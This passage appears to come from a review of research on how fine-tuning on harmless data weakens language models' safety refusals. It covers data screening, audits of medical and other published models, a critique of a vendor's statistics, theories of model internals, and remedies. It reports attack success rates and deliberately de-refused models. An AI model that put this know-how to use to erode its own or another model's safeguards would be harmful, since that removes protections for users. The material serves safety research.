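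Older scores did not carry over well to new models. On Qwen3 and Dolly, the 2024 gradient-matching method reversed the two extremes, with its "riskiest" group leading to a success rate of 3.5% and its "safest" group to 15.6%. An off-the-shelf model that rates answer safety did much better. Across the three models and two datasets, its riskiest and safest groups differed by 43.8 points on average, compared with 49.9 for SQSD, although it ordered the middle groups poorly.

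That result qualifies the common claim that content filters cannot detect these samples. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Llama Guard and similar tools failed to detect them. Guard models normally give a yes-or-no verdict, whereas a graded rating can separate two answers that would both pass. Ranking samples with a safety-rating model may be a reasonable first step for a company that cannot calculate gradients.

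Reddy and colleagues tested removal on a realistic scale by scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training chat models. Scoring took about an hour on eight high-end graphics cards. They then removed the fifth of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, this reduced attack success by up to 22% compared with training on the full collection, and it worked better than having a language model pick out the bad examples. General ability stayed about the same or improved. The test used specially optimised attack prompts, so it does not show how the models would handle plain requests. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) drops individual tokens and keeps the rest of each sample. It reports better safety and task performance than removing whole samples.

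### Lists, arithmetic and long answers

A simple rule about format would take less computation than any of these scores. The samples that He and colleagues selected were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that lists could damage safety more than samples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. After training on 100 samples from a group of similar list questions in Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the samples matched to harmful data.

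The paper attributes this to uniformity, on the theory that a model overfits to a narrow set of similar samples and loses its earlier training. But the Alpaca group in this test consisted of lists, so the result cannot show whether uniformity or the list format caused it.

Other findings do not point to a single format. *DataShield* reports that open-ended questions with longer answers carry the most risk, and lists may just be a common form of long answer. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed included arithmetic told as a story, failed attempts to use software tools, and direct coding tasks. Yet training on whole datasets of school mathematics usually weakens refusals only slightly. A company that deleted every bulleted answer would lose useful training material without good evidence that its model would refuse more reliably.

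### Why clean data are not enough

Screening works best on problems that are visible in a single sample, such as a slur, an account number or a wrong dose. Refusals also weaken through the combined effect of many samples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3 8B during training on Alpaca and found that its weights moved further in the danger direction as the dataset grew. Its final safety score was 3.8 with 3,000 samples and −0.3 with 50,000. Deleting the worst samples slows this movement but adds no examples of refusal. Adding such examples is a separate remedy that needs its own trials.

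The scores also depend on the model. When the researchers ranked samples with Qwen3 and trained Llama 3.1 on the "safest" group, Llama still answered 28.0% of the harmful questions. A company should therefore calculate scores with the model it plans to train.

Sometimes the samples that teach the task are also the ones that change the model's other behaviour. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, treat data selection as a trade-off between the two. Alongside a limit on the overall size of the weight change $\Delta\theta$, their method looks for the change that solves

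$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta \le \rho$$

The first expression is the expected improvement on the task, where $g$ is the gradient of the task's error. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's answers to a set of reference prompts, and $\rho$ is how much alteration the developer will accept. The method then picks the samples whose combined effect comes closest to the solution. In tests that included coding and medical questions, it kept task performance competitive and reduced unwanted changes. But if the weight changes that help the task are also those that most alter the reference answers, a strict limit reduces how much the model can learn, even from clean data.

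Chance also affects the outcome. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues tested, some runs crossed the researchers' threshold for weakened refusals and others did not, although only the random seed differed. Inspecting the data could not have shown which of those models would keep refusing.

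## Audits of published domain models

A company that downloads a medical or legal model receives the weights, but rarely the training data or settings. Without the data, the company cannot clean it, but it can still test the model. An *audit* compares specialist models already in use with their general-purpose counterparts by running the same safety tests on each pair.

Audits are realistic because they cover models that a hospital or law firm might actually install, whatever mixture of data, preference training and merging went into them. They are less controlled than experiments because two published models may differ in a dozen ways, whereas an experimenter can change the training data alone. The toxicity scores of community models and the comparison of two published telecom models with their makers' versions came from small audits of this kind.

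### One hundred models and contradictory scores

In a much larger audit, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models on both general-purpose and domain-specific safety benchmarks. The set combined widely used medical and legal models with controlled adaptations of open models, which they tested alongside the originals. Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

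Khan and colleagues use this result to criticise the common practice of assessing only the original model and assuming that its safety carries over. The result also counts against the habit of retesting the customised model on only one benchmark.

Some contradiction would appear even if fine-tuning changed nothing. Suppose a model's true safety stays the same, and its score on each of $k$ independent benchmarks moves up or down by chance. The probability that all the scores move in the same direction is

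$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

If scores on five benchmarks each rose or fell independently and with equal chance, all five would move in the same direction 1 time in 16, so about 94% of unchanged models would seem to improve on some tests and decline on others. Disagreement between benchmarks therefore matters only when the changes are bigger than those between repeated tests of one model. Khan and colleagues describe the changes as large, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

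A smaller audit shows such contradictions in individual models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight other versions of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's aligned version on 15 benchmarks, which they grouped into four scores. The table shows how seven of the eight differ from Meta's aligned version, in percentage points. Negative numbers are worse.

| Version | General harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless prompts | General ability |
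|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

CyberXP_Agent became much safer on cyber misuse but slightly less safe on general harmful requests, so an auditor with only one of those scores could have judged it either safer or less safe overall. All seven versions also scored lower on general ability, so some of the apparent safety gains may come from models becoming less able to help.

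The eighth version's developers had deliberately weakened its refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points below Meta's aligned version on general harmful requests. Either the change had little effect, or these tests do not reliably detect weakened refusals in a model this small.

By contrast, the average score of the published versions of Qwen3 1.7B on harmful requests did not fall. They deteriorated mainly by refusing more harmless prompts.

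### Fourteen medical models in charge of a robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto had medical models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or reply with commands drawn from 11 robot skills. GPT-5.4 judged each reply against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The *violation rate* is the share of replies that broke at least one principle.

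Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 medical models, out of the 72 models in the study, with general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14 had a lower violation rate than their counterpart. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average (p = 0.451), so a difference at least this large would be common if medical training had no consistent effect.

The results differed by developer and sometimes by model size. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

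This is weak evidence that medical training is harmless. If the 14 models were a random sample, the true share of medical models that end up safer could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The average is also of little use to a hospital, which will install one model and needs to know how training changed that model's safety.

The starting rates also matter, because a model that starts out breaking the principles on more than 60% of the instructions has more room to improve than to get worse. Most of the medical models descend from Llama, and all 17 Llama models in the study were above that rate.

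That may help explain why UltraMedical looks safe here, although it did far worse than the original model on the 1,100 written medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. The original's unsafe-response score on that test was already close to zero, so UltraMedical had almost no room to improve on it. Both results could be right, because a model might answer dangerous written questions more freely after medical training and still be better at recognising that a command would hurt a patient.

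### "22 times more likely"

In a May 2024 press release about an earlier, narrower audit, the security vendor Robust Intelligence (2024) said that fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response" than the original model. Cisco presents the same research as its own on its blog, where it also promotes its product for testing models.

One audit tested Llama 2 7B and three AdaptLLM models, which Microsoft researchers had adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It used 250 prompts selected from a set written to get round a model's refusals, and scored each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 4. Llama 2's replies scored above 1 on 1.6% of the prompts, compared with 26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6% for the three specialist models.

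The rate therefore rose about 17-fold. The figure of 22 compares *odds*, meaning the number of harmful replies for each harmless one. For the specialist model with the lowest rate, the two calculations are

$$\text{ratio of rates} = \frac{0.264}{0.016} = 16.5 \qquad \text{ratio of odds} = \frac{0.264/0.736}{0.016/0.984} \approx 22$$

When a rate rises, the odds always increase by a larger factor than the rate does, and the gap widens as the event becomes more common. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the rate by 1.8 and the odds by 9. Cisco's post uses "22 times more likely" near the top and "22 times greater odds" further down, and only the second is correct.

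Both ratios also depend on only 4 harmful replies out of 250 (1.6%) from the original model. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%, so the specialist models' rate might be 7 times as high, or 60 times. The raw counts are more informative. Harmful replies rose from 4 to between 66 and 69, which is a large increase however it is calculated.

The three specialist models hardly count as separate cases, because one research group made them all by the same method, which turns raw domain text into reading-comprehension exercises and mixes in general instructions. The results are almost identical across biomedicine, finance and law, so the method probably influenced them more than the subject did.

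Cisco does not make clear which model the AdaptLLM models were trained from. It describes them as "chat models" derived from Llama-2-7B, but also quotes the AdaptLLM researchers as training "LLaMA-7B", the name of an older base model. The Llama 2 model in the test was almost certainly Meta's aligned chat version, since a base model would not have avoided harm in 98.4% of its replies. If the AdaptLLM models began from a base model, the test compared a model that Meta had trained to refuse with three that may never have had such training.

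### Where the developer started

An audit measures the gap between a published model and its aligned counterpart. That gap has two parts. With $S$ for a safety score,

$$S_{\text{published}} - S_{\text{aligned}} = \left(S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{aligned}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{published}} - S_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The second bracket is the effect of the developer's own training. The first is zero only if the developer started from the aligned version.

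For Llama 3.2 1B, the first bracket can be as large as −17.5 points, which is the gap between Meta's base and aligned versions before outside developers modify either. Han and Takahashi count the base model as one of their eight fine-tuned versions, which lose 4.9 points on average on general harmful requests. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Aegis-SFT-DPO may be a second case. Its scores for harmful requests, cyber misuse and general ability are all close to the base model's, as one would expect if its developers had started from that model. In that case, their training raised its safety score by 3.3 points, although the audit records a loss of 14.2. Without these two models, the average loss falls to little more than one point.

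The comparison of the 14 medical models has the same weakness, because Nakao and Takemoto name the Llama, Qwen or Gemma release behind each model, but a release usually includes both a base and an aligned version. An auditor can reduce the uncertainty about which version the developers started from by testing the base version as well. If the specialist model scores like the base version, its developers may have started from it, though training that erased the aligned version's refusals could produce the same score.

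### Hidden recipes, prompts and judges

Two developers who start from the same aligned model can get very different results if one includes refusals in the training examples or adds preference training, perhaps without mentioning it in the model's description. Choices like these could explain UltraMedical's good result with the robot and Aloe's poor one, and the medical text might have had little effect on either.

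How auditors choose models also affects the average. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 published versions of four small models, cut the list to about 1,300 by keyword, and picked mainly from those with the best documentation. Developers who document their work may also take more care over safety, which would make the damage look smaller than it typically is. But the selection also deliberately included unsafe versions, which pushes the average the other way. Choosing widely used models, as Khan and colleagues partly did, makes an audit more relevant to the people who rely on them but less informative about the thousands of models that few people download.

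Prompt format is hard to standardise because each model is trained with its own markers and instructions. An auditor can give both models identical prompts, which may suit only one of them, or use the format each was trained on and lose the exact match. Prompt wording can also change results sharply. Nakao and Takemoto added short reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had violated the principles most often. MedGemma 4B's refusal rate on *harmless* instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. None of the 17 models' violation rates on harmful instructions fell below 71.9%, so MedGemma apparently refused nearly all harmless instructions while still failing most of the harmful cases. A test with a single prompt would not have revealed this instability.

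The judge may also react to a fine-tuned model's new style. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) measured this in a controlled test in *Lost in Refusal*. They trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. On Korean versions of harmful requests, the share of replies flagged by the guard model Qwen3Guard rose by 14.1 percentage points after training. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read samples of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They found smaller rises in unsafe replies, of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points.

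The decline was therefore real, but the guard overstated it by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. Over three training runs, the guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean replies to harmless prompts, so its results probably depended partly on the model's writing style. The study covers few models and one guard, so the exact correction will not transfer to other audits.

### Seven of fourteen against fifteen of sixteen

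The medical audit seems to conflict with the controlled experiments. Seth and colleagues found weaker refusals in 15 of their 16 combinations of model and training data, while only about half of the 14 published medical models were less safe than their counterparts. A gap this wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if all these results were independent. They are not, because the 16 combinations share four original models and the medical models belong to six series, but chance is still probably not the main reason for the gap.

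The difference in method is a better explanation. Seth and colleagues applied one simple recipe to every model and then tested for refusals of general harmful requests. The medical models came from many recipes, some of which may have included safety training, and were tested with commands that even the original models often obeyed. Results also differ among the experiments. Training on medical exam questions left refusals intact in all eight models that Cao and colleagues tested.

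The audits therefore contradict the rule that a specialist model is always less safe than its original. They do not overturn the finding that harmless data can weaken refusals, which depends on experiments that changed only the training. The word "medical" in a model's name does not predict whether the model became more or less safe, or by how much. Seth and colleagues reach a similar view from their controlled results, and recommend measuring each deployed model instead of inferring its safety from the subject of its training data. For a hospital considering UltraMedical, that means testing it on the tasks the hospital would use it for.

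## Theory and studies of model internals: why refusals weaken

A company that knew why refusals weaken might be able to predict which training data would weaken them, instead of testing every finished model. Researchers have proposed several explanations. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusals in all eight models, while training on school mathematics left refusals almost unchanged in seven of them. A good test of each explanation is whether it could have predicted this difference, rather than only describing the damage afterwards.

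Explanations for weakened refusals concern different parts of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The activations after the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its activations, even for harmful requests that were not in the training data.

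### The first few words of a reply

Safety training may mostly change how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this *shallow safety alignment*. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so a developer can make a model that passes safety tests by changing little more than how its replies begin.

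To see how deep the changes went, the researchers took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the aligned and base models at each token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. $D_k$ is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma, $D_k$ was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

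Suppose a model's reply must open with either a refusal or an answer. Suppose also that, in every model, replies that open with a refusal never contain harmful content and replies that open with an answer contain it 90% of the time.

| Model | Opens with a refusal | Opens with an answer | Harmful replies when sampling | Opening at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 90% | 81% | Answer |
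| Aligned | 60% | 40% | 36% | Refusal |
| Fine-tuned | 45% | 55% | 49.5% | Answer |

The divergence between the aligned and base models at the first token is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.9) \approx 0.75$. It is zero at every later token, because the models continue identically. Fine-tuning then moves 15 percentage points of probability from refusing to answering, so the probability of refusal falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The fine-tuned model now answers this request at temperature 0, even though its divergence from the aligned model is only about 0.05.

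Qi and colleagues suggest how harmless data could cause such a shift. Aligned models learn to open ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many fine-tuning examples start directly with the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the first tokens produce the largest weight changes, which may also affect how the model opens refusals. When the team trained Llama 2 to summarise chats from the SamSum dataset, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and only to 25.5% after more than 600.

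The team tested the idea by penalising changes to the first five tokens while raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which held the rate after SamSum to 3.2%. The gradual increase alone gave 3.8%, and the penalty alone gave 23.1%. Small early steps therefore protected refusals on this dataset, but it is unclear whether the opening tokens played a special role. On a dataset of database queries, either measure worked alone. Gemma's harmful replies hardly increased on either dataset even with ordinary training, which the theory does not explain.

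How shallow a model's safety is also depends on how its maker trains it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. A model with shallow refusals can still carry information about harm in its activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into partly written harmful replies, and found that the activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply grew longer.

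### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for refusal in the activations instead of the output, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They fed a model a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, recorded the activations $a(x)$ at one layer and token position, and subtracted the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

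This is the *refusal direction*. Adding it to the activations made chat models refuse harmless instructions, so it has a causal effect on refusals.

Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a signal for harmfulness, which appears in the text of the user's request, from a signal for refusal, which appears just after that text.

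If refusals depend on $r$, fine-tuning might weaken them by turning it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked three models during instruction tuning and found that the direction turned in all of them, most sharply early in training. The paper offers the link to lost safety as a guess, and Han and Takahashi found little support for it in the published models they audited. They measured the cosine between each version's direction and that of the maker's aligned model, which is 1 if the two match and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among versions of Llama 3.2 1B, but across all the audited models it was only weakly associated with how much their scores had fallen. Some models whose direction had barely moved still got worse.

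The original refusal direction can keep working after domain training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a published medical version. In the medical model, harmful and harmless prompts lay closer together along the refusal direction, and the layer under study contributed about a quarter less to the refusal signal. This shortfall arose because the signal from earlier layers was weaker, and changes to the layer's own weights accounted for almost none of it.

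Strengthening the original model's direction in the medical model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the direction recalculated from the medical model itself cut it only to 25%. This suggests that the later processing that produces refusals was still intact and responded best to the original direction. The medical model already refused all 100 plain requests in this test, so the comparison shows a benefit under attack but provides little evidence about ordinary use.

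### A safety region in the weights

Another idea is that safety depends on a small set of directions in the weights, called a *safety subspace*. If so, a developer could protect those directions and let everything else change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which refusals depended heavily on a particular 3% of a model's weights, but hardly at all on random samples of the same size.

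Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such a subspace contains anything specific to safety. They subtracted a base model's weights from the aligned model's, and broke the difference into separate directions ranked by size. The top $k$ directions form the candidate subspace, and a matrix $P_k$ extracts the part of any later weight change $\Delta$ that lies inside it. The share inside is

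$$E_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k \Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. About the same share of each update lay inside the subspace, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful update. For both updates, changes inside the subspace had a stronger effect than random changes of equal size, making the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two datasets and then removed the part of the update inside the subspace, harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together.

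The harmful update's main directions overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of the original alignment training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are general-purpose directions in which any training has large effects.

The study's objection is strong against subspaces defined by where alignment training moved the weights most. It is weaker against the broader idea of sensitive directions, because other researchers define these by how sharply the model's refusals respond to a change. The study's only harmless fine-tuning data were mathematics problems, which usually do little damage to refusals, so it cannot show whether Alpaca or Dolly would disturb the same directions more.

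### How an update that avoids safety can still damage it

Some methods try to protect refusals by allowing only updates at right angles to the safety gradient. A short calculation shows why that may fail. Let $L_s(\theta)$ be a safety loss that rises as refusals of harmful requests become less probable, $\theta^*$ the aligned model's weights, and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning makes. For a small change,

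$$L_s(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx L_s(\theta^*) + g_s^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_s\,\Delta$$

The gradient $g_s$ is the slope of the safety loss, and the matrix $H_s$ is its curvature. An update $\Delta$ at right angles to the gradient makes $g_s^{\top}\Delta$ zero but leaves the curvature term. If safety training has reached a minimum, $g_s$ is zero, so every update meets the right-angle condition.

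In a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, and a safety loss of $50a^2$, the initial slope of the loss is zero in both directions. Moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving $b$ by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

A more careful developer might check that training does not start out along $a$. Springer and colleagues argue that the path can bend towards it later. Suppose the company's own training loss is $-b + ab$. At the start its gradient is $(0,-1)$, so training moves only $b$. As $b$ grows, the slope along $a$ grows with it, and training starts to move $a$ too. In general, if training follows the gradient $g$ of the company's loss in very small steps, then $d\theta/dt = -g(\theta)$. Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, $\nabla g\, g$, and so

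$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

with $g$ and $\nabla g$ measured at the start. In the example $\nabla g\, g = (-1, 0)$, so $a \approx -t^2/2$ and the safety loss is about $12.5\,t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a "quartic law", in which damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training. It requires three conditions:

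- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, and sharply so.
- The company's training starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the company's loss bends the path towards them.

The derivation also assumes that the aligned model already behaves exactly as its maker intended, though according to the paper a weaker condition is enough. It requires a smooth loss and tiny steps, whereas real fine-tuning takes finite steps on random batches. The paper's bounds also leave an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so as stated they do not guarantee the law. A tighter analysis might fix this.

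The experiments test whether a finished model's weight change overlaps with the sensitive directions; they do not track damage over time. In full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that did more harm. With LoRA there was no clear relationship between overlap and harm, and training on SamSum or school mathematics left Llama 3.2 3B no more harmful than before. The latter result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

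Other measurements show an early rise instead of a slow start followed by a steep one. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weaker refusals, about two-fifths of the typical rise in harmful compliance came in the first eighth of training. If damage had followed $t^4$ throughout, that share would have been 1 in 4,096. This does not refute the quartic law, which covers only the earliest phase and concerns probabilities instead of compliance rates, but any quartic phase must have been very short.

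Wang and colleagues, who developed the SQSD score for training samples, did see a delay in the loss of safety. When they trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved towards their "danger direction" from the start. The weights moved quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed, which they compare to leaving a safe basin. If the weights move towards danger from the first step, their path does not need to curve for training to damage safety. However, a danger direction learned from harmful examples may differ from the sensitive directions in Springer's theory.

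### Recognising harm and refusing it

Refusals may weaken because the model's activations no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or because they still do but the step from that distinction to a refusal fails. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and call that step *routing*.

In one study, researchers trained all the weights of two aligned models on only 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then decoded the activations at each layer as if it were the last, to see which words the model favoured at that point. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to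 zero, which suggests the models did not have to relearn what harm is.

The same study tested the theory that samples whose gradients conflict with safety cause the damage. Even when the team picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, more than half of the attacks on Llama succeeded. The damage therefore does not depend on conflict, though conflict can make it worse.

Guo and colleagues place the failure in the last layer, but their evidence is weaker. They copied the aligned model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model and restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But after the last layer a model does little except convert activations into token probabilities, so this copy would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage arose. A better clue is that refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in some of the last layer's weights, compared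 with 1.2 times for science questions. The damage also extended beyond safety, as Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

Cao and colleagues ran a broader test. They fitted *linear probes* to each aligned model, which are weighted sums of activations that separate harmful from harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. For each one they calculated

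$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average probe score for each group of requests and $\sigma$ is the spread within the groups. The table gives the median $d'$ as a share of the aligned model's value. "Weakened" means that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Where the probe reads the activations | Refusals kept | Refusals weakened |
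|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token before the reply | 0.87 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact in every version of the model, even the most compliant. Just before the reply, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, a request asking how to rob a bank scored 1.02 just before the reply, before any extra training. After Llama was trained on Alpaca, that score fell to 0.52 and the model answered. After training on school mathematics, it was 1.01 and the model refused.

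Some change at that position is normal, since every kind of fine-tuning teaches the model new ways to start a reply. A probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there, but its drop in accuracy tracked the loss of refusals much less closely. In five of the eight models, the harmfulness signal had already weakened halfway through the layers. This agrees with the finding for the medical Llama, where the shortfall came from earlier layers, and is evidence against a fault confined to the last layer.

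These results seem to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. Their measure compares the main directions in which each group's activations vary, whereas the probes detect a boundary between the groups. Two groups can vary in the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Ponkshe and colleagues also took activations from the last token the model had generated, not from the request.

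A probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. The model computes the first word of its reply at the position just before the reply, so finding a weak signal there adds little to the finding that the model refuses less. The result at the end of the request is more informative because it makes it unlikely that these models had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. It also suggests that a repair should target the later step.

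### Why mathematics data do less harm

None of the explanations would have told a company beforehand that school mathematics is safer than Alpaca.

| Explanation | Why mathematics might do less harm | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | It changes the openings of refusals less | The per-token measurements cover chat summaries and database queries, not mathematics |
| Refusal direction | It turns or weakens the direction less | Turning is only weakly related to lost safety |
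| Safety subspace | Its updates avoid the subspace | Mathematics updates lie inside it as much as harmful ones do |
| Curvature | Its path bends less towards sensitive directions | The bend is too expensive to compute, and the effect of mathematics differs between models |
| Routing | It leaves the step to refusal intact | The probes agree, but only once training has begun |

In experiments by Springer and colleagues, 100 random mathematics problems did more harm than 100 random Alpaca examples to Qwen3 1.7B, but less harm to Llama 3.2 3B. The curvature theory could fit either result, because the curvature differs for each combination of model and data. Without a way to calculate the curvature beforehand, we cannot use the theory to predict which result to expect.

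The probe results fit best, even in the exceptional case of OLMo 2 13B, where mathematics training weakened refusals. The signal just before the reply fell further there than in any other LoRA run. This shows where the change occurs but not why OLMo reacted differently. The signal could still serve as an early warning, because in the typical run that ended with weaker refusals, it had already halved after 25 of the 200 training steps. Wang and colleagues' danger-direction score is available before the main training starts, but they tested it only on Alpaca and Dolly.

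Shallow alignment comes closest to an explanation, but it needs an extra assumption. Answers to school mathematics problems also go straight to the working, so under this theory they should disturb the first tokens too. Perhaps that disturbance stays confined to mathematics questions, while Alpaca's varied commands are more like those in a harmful-request test. Database queries are as narrow a task as mathematics, yet they raised Llama 2's harmful replies to 15.4%, compared with 3.3% for mathematics, so narrowness alone does not explain the lower figure.

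When Fraser and colleagues replaced human-written answers with the model's own, most of the harm disappeared. This result fits the theory but does not settle it, because the whole answer changed along with its opening. A sharper test would keep Dolly's human-written answers and replace only the first few words with those the aligned model would have used. If refusals still weakened, the openings could not be the main cause.

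## Trials of methods that preserve or restore refusals

Researchers have proposed more than thirty ways to preserve a model's refusals during customisation or restore them afterwards. For a company, the main practical difference is when each method acts, because that determines what the company needs to have. A hospital that trains its own model can change the training run, but one that downloaded a finished medical model can only edit the weights or intervene while the model is writing.

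| Method | When it acts | What the company must have |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | During training | Its training data, and harmful questions paired with refusals |
| Gradient surgery | During training | Its training data, the aligned model's weights and refusal examples |
| Sample selection | During training | Its training data and the aligned model's weights |
| Safe LoRA | After training | The LoRA update, and the weights of the maker's base and aligned versions |
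| SafeMERGE | After training | The same as for Safe LoRA, plus a second LoRA update trained on refusals |
| Task arithmetic | After training | The customised weights, and two reference models that differ in their safety training |
| SPECTRA | After training | The customised weights, the original aligned model, and sets of harmful and harmless prompts |
| Unlearning | After training | The customised weights, harmful answers to suppress and harmless ones to keep |
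| Activation steering | While the model writes | Access to the model's activations, and test prompts or a second aligned model |

### Mixing refusals into the training data

The simplest remedy is to mix harmful questions, each paired with a refusal, into the company's own training examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding just 3% safety examples (a few hundred) made a fine-tuned Llama model substantially safer without making it much less capable. When they added too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Later papers call this method SafeInstruct.

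In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) varied the number of refusals added when training four aligned models on PubMedQA, a large set of questions about biomedical research. The table gives the share of replies to DirectHarm requests that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.
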